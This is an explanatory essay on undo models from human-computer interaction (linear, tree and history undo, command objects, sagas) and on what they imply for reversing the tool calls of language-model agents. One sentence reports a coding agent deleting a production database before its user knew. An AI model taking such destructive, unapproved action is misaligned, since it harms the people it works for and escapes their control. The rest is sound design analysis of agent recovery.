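# Undo Models in Human-Computer Interaction as Precedents for Reversible AI Agents

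## What undo means and what it takes for granted

Undo is a command that reverses a user's action in a program and returns the work to an earlier state. By most accounts it first appeared in the File Retrieval and Editing System, a text program that Brown University began to develop in 1968. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto gave its Bravo editor an undo command in 1974, and programmers there assigned the command the shortcut Ctrl-Z. Apple later made Undo the first entry in the Edit menu of every standard Macintosh application. Programs also came to offer other ways to reverse an action or stop it in time, such as trash bins that hold deleted files, saved earlier versions, and dialog boxes that require the user to confirm an action.

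Software has offered undo for half a century, but designers built it for a person at a screen. Agents built on language models now edit files, query databases and send mail on people's behalf, and they sometimes make mistakes. How much of undo still works when an agent acts instead of a person?

### Agents, tool calls and the runtime

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent more briefly as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's Hannah Moran used nearly the same words at a workshop he attended.

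The model produces only text. To rename a folder, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format that specifies the tool and the folder's old and new names. Separate software, the agent runtime (Willison calls it a "harness"), carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. The runtime also keeps the records and can be set up to hold a call until a person approves it.

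This division of labour matters for undo because the model has no undo command of its own. The runtime, the program that the tool reached, or another tool call must reverse the agent's action.

### A command and an intention

In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) came to see undo as "a user intention to be supported by the system" rather than as a button. Earlier formal models had dealt with single users and with what the undo command does. Abowd and Dix studied editors in which several people work on one document at the same time, and also asked what people need when they recover from an error. The group setting led them to their view of undo because, as Dix recalls in *Undo and History*, the formal analysis confirmed that some nasty cases would always remain, whatever the button did.

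Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, distinguish two readings of undo. For the system, undo is a function, which usually moves the document back one step. For the user, it is the intention to recover a past situation, which any system function can serve. For example, a user can delete a mistyped letter or drag a shape back after moving it too far. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, call this implicit undo, and most everyday recovery probably works this way.

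The function of undo can differ from the user's intention even when one person is using one program. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced users of Microsoft Word had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some contexts. Part of the difficulty was that Word 5.1 treated a short run of typing, or most visits to a dialog box, as a single step, and users could not always predict where a step began.

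The gap between the intention to undo and the undo function is wider with an agent. A person at a keyboard both has the intention and presses the button. When an agent has done the work, the runtime may offer an undo function that the agent can call, but the intention belongs to the user, who may not yet know that anything has changed. An agent without an undo function can still carry out the user's intention with ordinary tools, for instance by restoring a folder's old name.

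### Inverse, compensation and irreversible effect

How much of a past situation anyone can recover depends on the effect being undone. An inverse is an action that exactly cancels the effect of another action, given the state that the other action left. If someone renames a folder from "Spring" to "Summer", the inverse is to rename it "Spring". But if a colleague has meanwhile created a new folder called "Spring", the state has changed, and the same rename will fail or cause a collision.

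A compensation is an action that makes up for an earlier effect without erasing it. If a shop charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the bank statement still shows both charges, along with the refund. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, connects this idea to the saga, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and pairs them with compensating steps that run if the transaction cannot finish.

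An effect is irreversible when it can be neither reversed nor compensated for. For example, if an email gives away a surprise party, the guest of honour cannot unread it, and an apology does not bring back the surprise. *Revisable by Design* also counts an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but too burdensome, so the boundary depends partly on a judgement about how much burden is acceptable.

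A compensation is easy to mistake for an inverse, which restores the prior state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes of reversibility and sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A complete log of an agent's actions can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. Similarly, restoring a document from a backup does not change what people have already read in the wrong version.

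*Human-Computer Interaction*, a standard textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, makes a related distinction between backward recovery, which returns to a prior state, and forward recovery, which accepts the present state and works from there towards the one the user wanted. Its example of forward recovery is a house of cards that collapses when the builder sneezes at the seventh level, leaving no option but to rebuild. Applying an inverse is backward recovery, and compensating is forward recovery.

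### The five steps of recovery

The same textbook defines recoverability as the ability to reach a desired goal "after recognition of some error". This takes a good deal of work before and after the reversal. For example, a writer who means to delete a sentence but deletes the whole paragraph has to notice the mistake before undoing it, and then still has to delete the sentence.

1. Noticing the mistake: the writer sees a gap where the paragraph stood.
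2. Finding the action at fault: it was the last key press.
3. Choosing a way back: undo will be quicker than retyping.
4. Reversing: the writer presses Ctrl-Z and the program restores the paragraph.
5. Checking the result: the writer looks, and the text is whole again.

The undo command performs only the fourth step. It seems to do more because the other four take so little effort in a word processor that the writer hardly notices them. A simple undo command also settles the second step in advance by treating the latest action as the one at fault.

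In harder cases, the other steps take effort again. Word 6 kept up to 100 past commands, and a user who wanted to go back some distance faced a menu of entries such as "typing" and "paste". In *Communication, Action and History*, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi describe this as a breakdown, in which the user stops doing the task and has to think in words about what they have just done. This is often not enough to find the right place to stop. In *Alas I am Undone*, Dix and colleagues point out that after going back a long way, the user needs to examine the document to tell whether it is in the right state, and that Word 6 allowed scrolling in the middle of an undo for this reason.

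Thimbleby (1991) argued that undo is useful only if the user knows about the mistake and the mistake can be undone. His example was the Macintosh clipboard, which could leave users unaware of a mistake, so they had no reason to use undo even though the command was implemented correctly.

A person need not perform all five steps. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends that agent and user share responsibility for recovery. There is also some evidence that the reversing step helps agents. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, agents did better when researchers returned them to a suitable earlier state than when the researchers reset the environment. The researchers supplied that state, however, so the study is much better evidence that returning to a suitable state helps than that agents can find one themselves.

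### Four assumptions of desktop undo

Desktop undo works as well as it does because four conditions usually hold: someone watches the result, mistakes soon become visible, the program controls all the state it changed, and only one actor works at a time. Early designers had little need to state these conditions because desktop use already met them.

In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman asked why some programs delighted their users. Part of his answer was that their operations were rapid, incremental and reversible, and immediately showed their effect on the object of interest. Video game players who steer a spaceship too far left simply steer right. They need no error message, because they can see the result and easily correct it. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) keeps both visibility and reversibility, with one rule for feedback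 on every user action and another for easy reversal, which relieves anxiety and encourages people to explore.

**Someone watches the result.** Shneiderman's favourite contrast was with the line editor, an older kind of program in which the user gave one command to change text and another to see the result. An agent that works out of view leaves its user in roughly the same position. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), Shneiderman complained that designs for autonomous agents rarely let users monitor the agent's performance, and warned that people surprised by an adaptive system might be unable to interpret the change or restore the previous state. The complaint still applies, although the agents of the 1990s were far simpler than today's.

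In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine 695 publicly reported incidents and argue that older design guidance assumed the user was present for every output, because it was still the user who acted on the world. More autonomous agents work for longer without a person involved. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. Incident reports cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that undo may have to remain available until an absent user returns.

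**Undo assumes that the user will notice a mistake soon.** Early versions of Word treated each typed character as a separate action and could undo only the last one. A user who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually pressed several more keys before realising it, and undo could no longer restore the passage. Dix, Finlay and colleagues point out that single-step undo works only if the user recognises the error before doing anything else. A longer history gives the user more time, but every further action makes the faulty one harder to find and may depend on its result. Agents can make many calls before anyone looks, and a wrong number in a spreadsheet cell looks just like a right one. How well people and agents notice such errors needs to be tested by experiment.

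**The program owns all the state it changed.** A word processor can restore a paragraph because the paragraph and the record of its deletion are both in the program's own memory. Even on the desktop, Word's undo did not cover saving a file, so a user who regretted a save had to turn to backups. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats this ownership as the main difference between desktop undo and recovery from an agent's work. Traditional undo reverts local memory structures, whereas actions across several applications leave effects outside any one of them, and restoring a saved state does not remove those effects. The paper's prototype therefore labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Clearing a draft text field is reversible, a mistaken notification can be compensated for with a cancellation message, and a completed financial settlement is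 irreversible because nothing in the interface can undo it.

**Undo assumes that one actor works at a time.** Dix's *Moving Between Contexts* gives the standard puzzle. Alison and Brian are editing the same document. Alison performs an action, Brian performs another, and then Alison presses undo. Global undo reverses Brian's action because it came last, while local undo reverses Alison's. In nearly all shared editors Alison would expect local undo, which is harder to provide because the program must remove her action while keeping a later one that may depend on it. Dix adds that a single user faces the same difficulty after performing both actions and then realising that the first was wrong. An agent's user may face both versions at once, since the agent's own later calls and other people's changes may both follow the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi note that restoring a saved copy brings back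 the earlier file but can erase a colleague's later work.

### A shared project with one wrong number

Consider an agent whose task is to tidy a project folder that a small team shares. It makes five tool calls:

1. It changes a total in the budget file from 400 to 450.
2. It renames the project folder.
3. It deletes a draft.
4. It emails the team a link.
5. It edits a second file.

A colleague then opens the budget file and edits it. Call 1 is the mistake, because the total should have stayed at 400. The other four calls are what the team wanted, and the colleague's edit is legitimate.

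None of the four assumptions holds. Nobody watched the total change, and 450 looks as plausible as 400. The email is in the team's inboxes, which the program that holds the files can't reach. The budget file is now in a renamed folder and contains both the error and a colleague's work. Pressing global undo once would remove the colleague's edit, and pressing local undo once on the agent's behalf would remove call 5. The budget would still show 450 in either case.

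## Linear, branching and history undo

One press of undo does not repair the shared budget, so the user would have to press it again. The second press may go back another step, restore the action that the first press removed, or do nothing, depending on how the program records past actions.

A program needs such a record because it can't always work out the previous document from the current one. *Concepts and Implications of Interactive Recovery* (Gordon, Leeman and Lewis, 1984) gives the example of a command that changes every "a" to "b". It turns both "abcd" and "bacd" into "bbcd", so the result and the command don't determine which text to restore.

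### Single-step undo and the script model

Single-step undo keeps the smallest record, holding only the current state and the one before it. Each new action overwrites the older of the two. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, compare several undo models on a list of five actions, A B C D E. With single-step undo, the user can reverse E but cannot then reverse D. Mancini and colleagues call the moment when a decision becomes irrevocable a commitment point, and under single-step undo every new action is a commitment point for the action before it.

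In many such programs, a second press of undo brings E back. This is called flip undo, and the editor vi and Word 5 both used it. Each press swaps the program's two stored states, so the program needs no separate redo command.

With either form, only call 5 of the shared project would still be open to reversal by the time anyone looked.

Going further back takes a longer record. The script model, which Archer, Conway and Schneider published in 1984, describes that record as three lists. The *user history* contains everything the user has done, including every undo and redo, and it only grows. The *active script* contains the commands that count towards the present document. The *pending script* contains the commands that undo has taken out of the active script and that redo can put back. Mancini and colleagues trace the lists for a user who types two words, presses undo and then presses redo:

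| Latest action | User history | Active script | Pending script | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type "hi" | type "hi" | type "hi" | empty | hi |
| type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |
| undo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo | type "hi" | type "everybody" | hi |
| redo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo, redo | type "hi", type "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |

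The text is always what the active script would produce from an empty document. The redo returns the text and both scripts to their state before the undo, but leaves the user history two entries longer.

The lists describe how a program behaves, and the program doesn't have to store them in this form. A runtime that logs every tool call already has something close to a user history. To track which of those calls still have an effect, it also needs the equivalent of an active script.

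### Two undos and a new action

Linear undo lets the user move back through the active script one command at a time, and forward again with redo. Models that allow several steps differ mainly in what happens when the user goes back and then does something new. For example, if the user does A B C D E, undoes E and D, and then does F, the model determines what happens to D and E.

Microsoft Word discards undone commands when the user issues a new one. In the script model, this means that any new command empties the pending script. *Object-based Linear Undo model* (Zhou and Imamiya, 1997) illustrates why a designer might want this. A user draws a circle, moves it, undoes the move and deletes the circle. Redo can no longer repeat the move because the circle is gone. Emptying the pending script avoids this problem, but the user can no longer redo any of the commands that were in it.

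A program can also keep D and E in the list and track its place with a pointer, as the Interlisp programming system did. Prakash and Knister show that F then goes in ahead of them, which gives A B C F D E with the pointer after F. If the user presses redo, the program applies D to a document that already contains F, producing a document that has never existed before. The user cannot get the earlier document back with undo and redo alone, and has to undo F and then repeat D and E by hand.

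*US&R* (Vitter, 1984) stores the command history as a tree. If a user runs C, D and E, undoes D and E, and then runs F, C has two branches, one with D and E and the other with F. The user can later undo F and redo D and E. The name stands for undo, skip and redo, where skip lets the user pass over a command while redoing the ones after it. A redo command is ambiguous at a fork, so the system lists the possible meanings for the user to choose from.

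Gordon and colleagues explain why some such choice is unavoidable. If a writer inserts text A, undoes it, inserts text B and undoes that too, both texts are one step ahead of the original report. A plain redo command doesn't specify which one to restore, so redo has to take a branch as a parameter for the user to be able to reach every past state.

Moolenaar's *Undo and redo* describes two ways to move through past texts in the text editor Vim. The ordinary undo and redo commands do not reach every past text, but two further commands step through all of them in chronological order. In his example, a user starts with "one two three", deletes the first word letter by letter, restores it, and then deletes the second word in the same way. Ordinary undo leads straight back to "one two three", while stepping back chronologically also passes through the texts in which the first word was missing.

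History undo keeps a single list and never removes anything from it. When the user undoes E, the program carries out the inverse of E and adds that inverse to the end of the list as a new action. If −E stands for the inverse of E, the list after the user undoes two actions and then does F is A B C D E −E −D F. The editor Emacs works this way. According to *Undo*, a page of the Emacs manual, consecutive undo commands go further back until the user gives any other command. From then on, the undos count as ordinary changes that the user can undo.

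In the next table, a run of letters such as ABC stands for the document after those actions.

| Model | Record after undo, undo, F | Document | Earlier documents still within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step (flip) | Two states only, since the second undo brought E back | ABCDEF | ABCDE |
| Linear, redo list emptied | A B C F | ABCF | ABC, AB, A and the start |
| Linear, redo list kept | A B C F, then D E waiting for redo | ABCF | ABC, AB, A and the start |
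| Tree | A B C, then one branch with D E and one with F | ABCF | All |
| History | A B C D E −E −D F | ABCF | All |

This completeness makes history undo require more key presses. Getting from ABCF back to AB takes two presses with linear undo but six with history undo, because the program first removes F, then restores D and E, and then removes E, D and C. Mancini and colleagues remark that no amount of experimenting with Emacs seemed to reveal the rule. HyperCard's "back" command followed the same rule but seemed less confusing to them. They suggest thinking of history undo as a video recorder that keeps recording while the user rewinds.

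Emacs has since gained a command that continues undoing earlier changes without restoring what the user has just undone. An add-on also replaces the single list with a visible tree. According to its description in the software catalogue of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, the confusion comes from treating a branching history as a straight line.

The extra key presses would not be a problem for an agent. A record that only grows has a clear advantage for its work, because a mistaken reversal can be undone like any other mistake, and a person who reads the record later can see that a reversal took place. Programmers know this pattern from the version-control system git. *Emacs' Undo*, a short online guide, likens history undo to git's "revert", which adds a new change that cancels an old one, rather than to "reset", which moves back to an older version.

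In practice, all these records have a size limit. By default, Emacs starts to discard the oldest entries once a document's undo data passes about 160,000 bytes. That is plenty for a person typing, but an agent that repeatedly rewrites one long file could reach the limit after a handful of calls, and would then lose the ability to undo the earliest ones.

### Why undo cannot cancel itself completely

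Mancini and colleagues report a proof that no realistic system can have an undo that always returns it to its state before the last action, including when that action was itself an undo.

1. The user types "hi" and presses undo. By assumption, the system is now exactly as it was at the start.
2. Suppose the user had typed "everybody" instead and pressed undo. The system would again be exactly as it was at the start, so it would be in the same state as after step 1.
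3. The user presses undo once more. Two undos in a row are supposed to cancel out, so the document must now read "hi" if the user had typed "hi", and "everybody" if the user had typed "everybody".
4. But the system was in the same state in both cases, and one command in one state can have only one result. The states with "hi" and "everybody" must therefore be identical.

The same argument works for any two actions, so every action available at the start, including undo, must lead to the same state. The system therefore has at most two states, and every command switches between them, as with a lamp that has a single push-button.

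The proof is about the system's full state, which includes the document state and whatever the program stores to make undo possible. The document state is what the system would contain if it had no undo. People who see the proof often object that their editor has the property, because in vi and Word 5, undo takes back an edit and a second undo takes back the first undo. They are looking only at the document state.

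Flip undo illustrates the difference. Suppose the program keeps two versions of a text, the current draft on screen and an older one in reserve.

- Before the edit: reserve = older version, screen = draft.
- After the edit: reserve = draft, screen = edited draft.
- After undo: reserve = edited draft, screen = draft.

The screen shows the same draft before the edit and after the undo, but the undo history has changed, so the next undo would produce a different text.

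An undo can restore the full state from before an ordinary command only by discarding all trace of that command, which makes redo impossible. Mancini and colleagues cite a proof that every undo of this strict kind is equivalent to pure backtracking, in which the user can only go back and issue new commands from there.

Gordon and colleagues had already identified the conflicting wishes behind the puzzle. If undo restores a state so completely that no later command can detect a difference, no redo can reverse the undo. And if repeated undos step back through a series of edits, undo cannot also cancel itself. Suppose a writer makes two insertions in a report and presses undo twice. They may want the original report back, or they may have changed their mind after the first undo and want the second insertion back. Both expectations are reasonable, and some text editors of the time followed the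 first while others followed the second.

### Undo as one of the agent's tools

The proof does not depend on who gives the commands, so it also applies when a runtime offers undo to an agent as a tool. The runtime's developers have to decide what a second undo call does and explain it to the model, because a description such as "reverses the last action" does not specify this.

The choice between flip and linear undo matters when an agent repeats a call. Suppose an undo succeeds, but the connection drops before the result arrives and the agent sends the call again. The second call brings the mistake back under flip undo, and undoes an earlier, correct action under linear undo.

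An undo tool is safer if it takes the state to return to as an argument, rather than the number of steps to go back. Vim numbers every change in increasing order, and a user can jump to the text as it stood after change 12, for example. An agent could repeat that request harmlessly as long as nobody had edited the file in the meantime. With step counts, Gordon and colleagues point out that if each undo adds an entry to the history, the user has to go back one more step each time to reach the same past state.

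The agent's transcript is also part of the full state. The model uses the earlier calls and results in it to choose its next call, and restoring a file does not remove them. If the agent performs the undo itself, the transcript includes the reversal. But if the user presses undo in the spreadsheet, the file contains 400 again while the latest value in the transcript is still 450. The agent may then copy the wrong total into another document. Rereading the file first would prevent this. Some agent products can also rewind the conversation along with the files.

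An agent's use of undo can also confuse the user. Suppose an agent undoes one of its own mistaken edits without telling the user, then does something elsewhere, and the user presses undo in the same document. In Word, this would reverse an earlier edit. With history undo, the latest change in the document may be the agent's reversal, so pressing undo would restore the mistake. A user who doesn't know that the agent used undo can't predict which will happen.

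### Undoing back to the first call

Suppose the runtime keeps a linear record of the agent's five calls in the shared project, and the user undoes them in reverse order to reach call 1, which entered the wrong budget total.

The runtime undoes call 5 first, which removes an edit the team wanted from the second file. It then reaches call 4, the email, which has no inverse. It can stop there with the budget still wrong, send a message asking people to ignore the link, or skip the email and continue. If it continues, it restores the draft that call 3 deleted, provided it kept a copy. It then restores the folder's old name, which may break the link that everyone has just received. It reaches the total only after these steps.

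Even that last step is uncertain because the colleague later edited the file. If the runtime restores its old copy, it will erase that edit. Changing only the one number would preserve the edit, but the colleague may have adjusted other figures to fit 450.

The user now has the right total but has lost four calls that did not cause the mistake. Linear redo does not help because it begins with the action the user undid last, which is call 1, so it would restore the mistake first. Vitter's skip command lets the user pass over call 1 and redo the other four, but redoing call 4 sends the team a second email.

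Prakash and Knister raised two objections to removing an early action from a shared document by undoing everything back to it and then repeating the later commands. Other people may briefly see their work vanish for no apparent reason, and the repeated commands may give wrong results without the earlier action. Agents make both problems worse, since repeating an agent's calls can affect things outside the document.

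A tree or a history list would preserve more of the past here, but both would still reverse calls 5, 4, 3 and 2 before reaching call 1. Once someone knows the total is wrong, it is much simpler to make a sixth call that sets it to 400. Selective undo aims at the same result by reversing one chosen action and leaving the later ones in place.

*UNDO*, a set of course notes from UC Irvine, observes that users easily understand why they cannot undo an action with effects outside the program, but have more trouble when a purely local action, such as saving a file, is permanent. Those users performed the action themselves, whereas someone who undoes a batch of an agent's calls may not know that one of them sent an email. The runtime can identify such calls and list them before it starts the undo.

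### The unit of undo

So far, each letter and each tool call has counted as one step. How a step is defined affects how much good work an undo removes along with the bad.

Text editors use fixed rules to decide how much typing one undo reverses. According to an older GNU manual for Emacs programmers, Emacs groups up to twenty consecutive typed characters so that users need not remove a sentence letter by letter. Vim treats all the changes made by one typed command as a single undo block. Programmers can merge a change into the previous block, but Moolenaar warns that this may prevent the user from undoing properly. Users can also split a long insertion into smaller blocks, such as one per sentence.

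Mancini and colleagues separate this decision by the system from the user's later decision about how many of the system's steps to go back. The user's choice is easier when the steps are recognisable. Word 6's menu listed commands, while the early web browser Netscape Navigator listed the pages the user had visited. A page title identifies a state, and people can often recognise a state without remembering how they got there. A list of an agent's tool calls has the same weakness as Word's menu, because ten entries that all read "edit file" do not help anyone find the wrong total.

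For an agent, at least four units are possible:

- **Keystroke.** This matters mainly for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It is too small for most recovery, since one change to a spreadsheet may take a click, several characters and the Enter key.
- **Tool call.** The runtime can identify this unit without any help, because each call has a definite start and end. Its size varies enormously, however. One call may correct a single number, while another runs a script that rewrites hundreds of files.
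- **User request.** This unit comes closest to Vim's block, since it covers everything that followed from one instruction. It also keeps together calls that make sense only as a group, such as moving a file and then updating the links to it.
- **Whole task.** This is the easiest unit to explain to a user who wants everything back as it was. It covers the longest period, so it is also the most likely to include emails and to collide with later work.

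Tidying the shared project was one request and one task, so undoing either of these larger units would undo all five calls. Of the four units, only the tool call separates the wrong total cleanly from the rest. The tool call would be a bad choice if the agent had instead moved a file, updated half the links and stopped, because undoing one call would leave a different half-finished state.

A runtime can record individual calls and group them by request, so it doesn't have to use one unit of undo for every case. Zhou and Imamiya built something similar for a drawing program. When a user moved one rectangle, the program automatically moved another that was tied to it. Their system recorded both moves as one unit and normally reversed them together. If the user tried to undo the changes to only one of two linked objects, the system prompted the user to choose whether to include the other. The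 software can find the link because a rule in the program created it. It is often harder to determine which of an agent's calls depend on one another, and the model's own account of its plan may be the only evidence.

A request may also affect several documents with separate undo histories. Emacs keeps an undo record for each open document, and undo applies only to the current one. If an agent renames a function in six files, a person has to undo the change in each file, unless the runtime keeps its own record of all six changes.

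### One actor and a closed document

Adding entries to a list, moving a pointer and growing a branch work the same way whether a person or an agent gives the command, as does much of the other machinery. The same limits also apply, so an agent's undo cannot cancel every command including itself, and a plain redo command remains ambiguous at a fork.

The guarantee that undo leads back to a real past state is more fragile. Mancini and colleagues exclude collaborative and real-time applications when they specify undo policies. In their model, the next state depends only on the present state and the next command, and every command passes through the system that keeps the history. Someone who edits the budget file through another program breaks the second condition. The runtime's list then still correctly records what the agent did, but it omits that person's changes to the file.

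Software can detect when a saved undo history no longer matches its document. Vim can save a document's undo history to disk and reload it later. It stores the history with a hash, a short code computed from the document's contents. If the contents have changed, the hash no longer matches, and Vim ignores the history because applying it would corrupt the text. Vim also normally ignores a history file if a different user owns the document.

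An agent runtime could make the same check before each reversal. In the shared project, the check would pass for the second file and fail for the budget. The failure would show that somebody had changed the budget after call 1, but not whether the change depended on the wrong total. The colleague, or someone who can ask them, would have to decide that.

Linear undo also relies on users remembering what they did. The Emacs manual advises users who can't remember whether they changed a document on purpose to undo once and look. When they see the last change disappear, they will know whether they meant to make it, and can restore it if they did. This works well for someone who did the typing, but if an agent made the change, a user who sees 450 turn back into 400 has no such memory and needs to know what the total should have been.

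## Command objects that record how to reverse an action

The undo models above determine which action to reverse next, but not how to reverse it. Programs often handle this with a command object, a stored record of what the program needs to carry out an action and to reverse it. An agent's tool call already contains the information needed to carry out the action, but not necessarily to reverse it.

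### From an action to an object

Without command objects, a menu item simply runs some code, and nothing about the action remains once the code has finished. With them, a change to the budget total goes like this:

1. The user types 450, and the program creates an object containing the file, the cell and the new value.
2. The program calls the object's "do" method, which reads the old value, 400, stores it in the object and only then writes 450.
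3. The program puts the object on a stack, a list from which the latest entry comes off first.
4. When the user presses undo, the program takes the top object off the stack and calls its "undo" method.
5. That method writes 400 back into the cell.

In pseudocode:

```
command SetTotal(file, cell, new_value):
    do:    old_value = read(file, cell)
           write(file, cell, new_value)
    undo:  write(file, cell, old_value)

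run(command):   command.do();  stack.push(command)
undo_last():    stack.pop().undo()
```

The last two lines are the same for every kind of command. Moving a shape and deleting a paragraph need different methods to reverse them, but both commands can go on the same stack. Commands also differ in what they have to store. To reverse a move of ten pixels to the right, the program needs only the distance, but to reverse a deletion it needs everything the user deleted.

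In *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects*, Myers and Kosbie (1996) credit MacApp, Apple's framework for building Macintosh programs, with introducing command objects to support undo. The pattern organises the undo code, but a programmer still has to write an undo method for each kind of command. Myers and Kosbie say that providing undo for every operation is one of the most difficult tasks in programming an interactive application.

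### Many small actions under one command

A single user action often involves several program actions. When someone chooses Cut from a menu, the program follows the mouse, highlights the menu item and removes the selected object. MacApp had a single layer of commands, but Amulet, the toolkit Myers and Kosbie describe, gives each layer its own command object and links it to a parent in the layer above. The lowest command runs first, then its parent, and so on up to Cut, which removes the object and saves it so the user can undo the cut later.

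Only the top command appears in the undo list, and its children are stored with it. If a user undoes a colour change, the shape and the colour picker both return to the old colour, because each command restores its own part of the interface. When a user adjusts several settings in a dialog box before pressing OK, Amulet links those adjustments to the final command without running it early.

The list also includes some commands that Amulet cannot undo. The command for saving a file, for example, has an empty undo method and appears greyed out, so the user can see that it ran. If one command deleted several objects, the user can expand it and restore just one of them. Myers and Kosbie initially thought that programmers could build applications this way without much difficulty, but they had not yet tested whether users could pick the right command from the list.

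A runtime for agents that operate a computer through its screen could use a similar hierarchy to group clicks and keystrokes under a heading such as "change the budget total from 400 to 450". In Amulet, however, a programmer links the commands in advance, while an agent chooses its sequence of actions during the task. The model would have to write the heading during the task too, and might get it wrong.

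An agent runtime would also have to reverse actions in a different order. Amulet runs the undo methods from the lowest layer upwards, the same order in which it ran the commands, because higher commands often use values from lower ones. An agent's calls usually follow one another instead of forming layers. If an agent renames a file and then edits it under the new name, the runtime should reverse the edit before the renaming, or the edit's undo method won't find the file under that name.

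### What a tool call leaves out

A tool call is like a command object with an empty undo method. It contains the tool's name and arguments, and most runtimes log it with the result, but three things are usually missing.

A call that sets a cell's total to 450 does not record that the previous total was 400. To make the call reversible, the runtime has to read the cell first, but some tools provide no way to read the values they change.

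An agent can reverse a rename with another rename, but it needs a separate delete tool to reverse the creation of a file. The agent may have permission to create files but not to delete them.

Applying a recorded reversal requires the authority to make the change. A desktop program that changed its own document can normally change it back. An agent's access may have expired by the time someone notices the mistake, or the agent may have removed its own access to a folder and be unable to restore it.

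For the shared project, a complete record would look like this:

| Call | Already in the tool call | To save before the call | Way back | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the total | File, cell, 450 | The old value, 400 | Write 400 | Edit the budget file |
| 2. Rename the folder | Old and new names | The folder's permanent identifier, if it has one | Restore the old name if it is still free | Rename the folder |
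| 3. Delete the draft | File name and location | Full contents and sharing settings | Recreate the file from the copy | Create files and share them |
| 4. Email the link | Recipients and text | Nothing that would permit an inverse | Send a correction | Send mail in the user's name |
| 5. Edit the second file | File and new passage | The old passage | Put the old passage back | Edit the second file |

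Only call 2 contains its own inverse. For call 1, saving a single number would have been enough to make the later repair easy.

When the runtime writes the record also matters. In the pseudocode, the object goes on the stack after the action finishes, which is fine inside one program. With an outside service, the action can succeed but the reply can get lost. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents' ability to recover separately from their ability to do the task, uses the example of a payment service that charges a customer just before the connection drops. The agent receives only a timeout. A runtime that records only confirmed calls would have no entry for the charge, so it should write the entry before the call and mark it unconfirmed until it has checked with the service. The benchmark has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios from eight business areas, with faults at different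 points relative to the outside change.

### Compensation where no inverse exists

The email in call 4 needs a compensation instead of an inverse. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes how software can organise compensations, as a way to solve a problem with slow database transactions. A database normally locks everything a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so a transaction that takes hours delays any others that need the same data. If the transaction fails, the database restores the old values from its log.

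In a saga, each step releases its locks as soon as it finishes. If the steps are T1, T2, …, Tn and the compensation for step Ti is Ci, the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

- all steps succeed: T1, T2, …, Tn
- the saga stops after step j: T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The drawback of releasing the locks is that other people can see and use the result of a step before the saga is complete. Suppose a flight has 80 reserved seats, a saga reserves another, and then a second customer reserves one too, making 82. A command object that undid the saga's step by restoring the old value would write 80 and lose the second customer's reservation. Garcia-Molina and Salem's compensation subtracts one instead, which leaves 81.

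Subtraction has its own weakness. Running it twice by accident removes somebody else's seat, while writing the old value twice does no further damage. Cancelling the reservation by its number would avoid both problems, but an agent's tools would need to return reservation numbers and the runtime would need to store them.

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the system logs every saga command and the details that the compensation will need before it acts on the command. After a crash, the log shows which compensations still have to run. A compensation can itself fail, for instance because of a bug, and then the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having alternative code ready or asking a programmer to repair the compensation, which they admit is inelegant but consider practical.

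"Sagas" (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) acknowledges that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation, but a second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a message to the bank can stop a cheque. Where compensations are hard to write, the paper suggests that the system save its progress and retry the remaining steps until they succeed. Retrying would suit an agent that crashed halfway through tidying a folder, but not one that had taken the wrong action.

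All five calls in the shared project succeeded, so a saga would have ended normally with the wrong total in place.

### Deciding when an agent should go back

Systems that apply these ideas to agents therefore need a test for whether a successful action was also a good one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses separate agents to check the work against rules. In the paper's main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. The compensation for each booking is its cancellation. If the return flight is unavailable, the system cancels the earlier bookings in reverse order and replans the affected part of the trip.

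SagaLLM supplies much of what a plain tool call lacks. For each operation, it records the inputs, the outputs, the model's stated reasons, the compensation and the conditions for using it. It keeps details such as booking numbers and cancellation deadlines. It also stores a graph of the dependencies between operations, so that it can work out what else to cancel. Chang and Geng's travel example allows for cancellation fees, so a full compensation may leave the traveller poorer, even though the paper describes the result as a return to the original state.

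The checks can catch an action that succeeded but was wrong if it breaks a rule somebody wrote down. A rule that the budget's total must equal the sum of its lines could have caught the 450. Without such a rule, nothing would have triggered a compensation.

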